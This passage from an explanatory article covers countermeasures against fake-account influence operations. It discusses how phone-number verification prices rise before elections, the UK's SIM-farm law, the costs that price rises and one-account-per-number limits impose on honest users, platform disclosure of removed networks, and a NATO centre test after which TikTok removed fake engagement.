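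One country can't easily raise the price alone, because an operator can use a phone number from anywhere. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the Cambridge researchers, points out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing. WhatsApp and Telegram users can see one another's numbers, so a foreign number may expose an operator. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices for those countries rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

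This suggests that local rules on SIM cards would do more if platforms showed where an account came from. X has started to label accounts by country, though the University of Cambridge says many sellers offer ways around the labels. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, and the researchers say they could use their index to show whether prices change once the law takes effect.

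Maleki and colleagues show that raising the price of a phone number can hurt honest users more than operators. In the earlier example, an increase from 50 cents to a dollar adds 50 cents for somebody with one account but only 10 cents per account for an operator who puts five on each number. Limiting each number to one account would instead raise the operator's cost per account from 20 cents to 60 without raising the cost for somebody with one account, though it would inconvenience families who share a phone. Neither measure would affect accounts operators have already registered, and stricter identity checks could endanger people who need to criticise their government anonymously.

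### Publishing what was removed

Disclosure reduces reach only indirectly, because it doesn't itself hide any posts. If a platform shares the names and posts of a network, other companies can look for the same operators, journalists can avoid quoting them, and researchers can check whether the accounts were fake and whether they had an audience. DiResta says the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 such analyses between 2019 and 2024. A vague announcement helps much less and can bring a network more attention than its own posts did.

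Outside checks can also lead to removals. At the end of the NATO centre's 2025 test, TikTok was the only platform to respond to the researchers. After the researchers shared a sample of the posts with TikTok, the fake engagement disappeared from those posts but stayed on the ones they hadn't shared.
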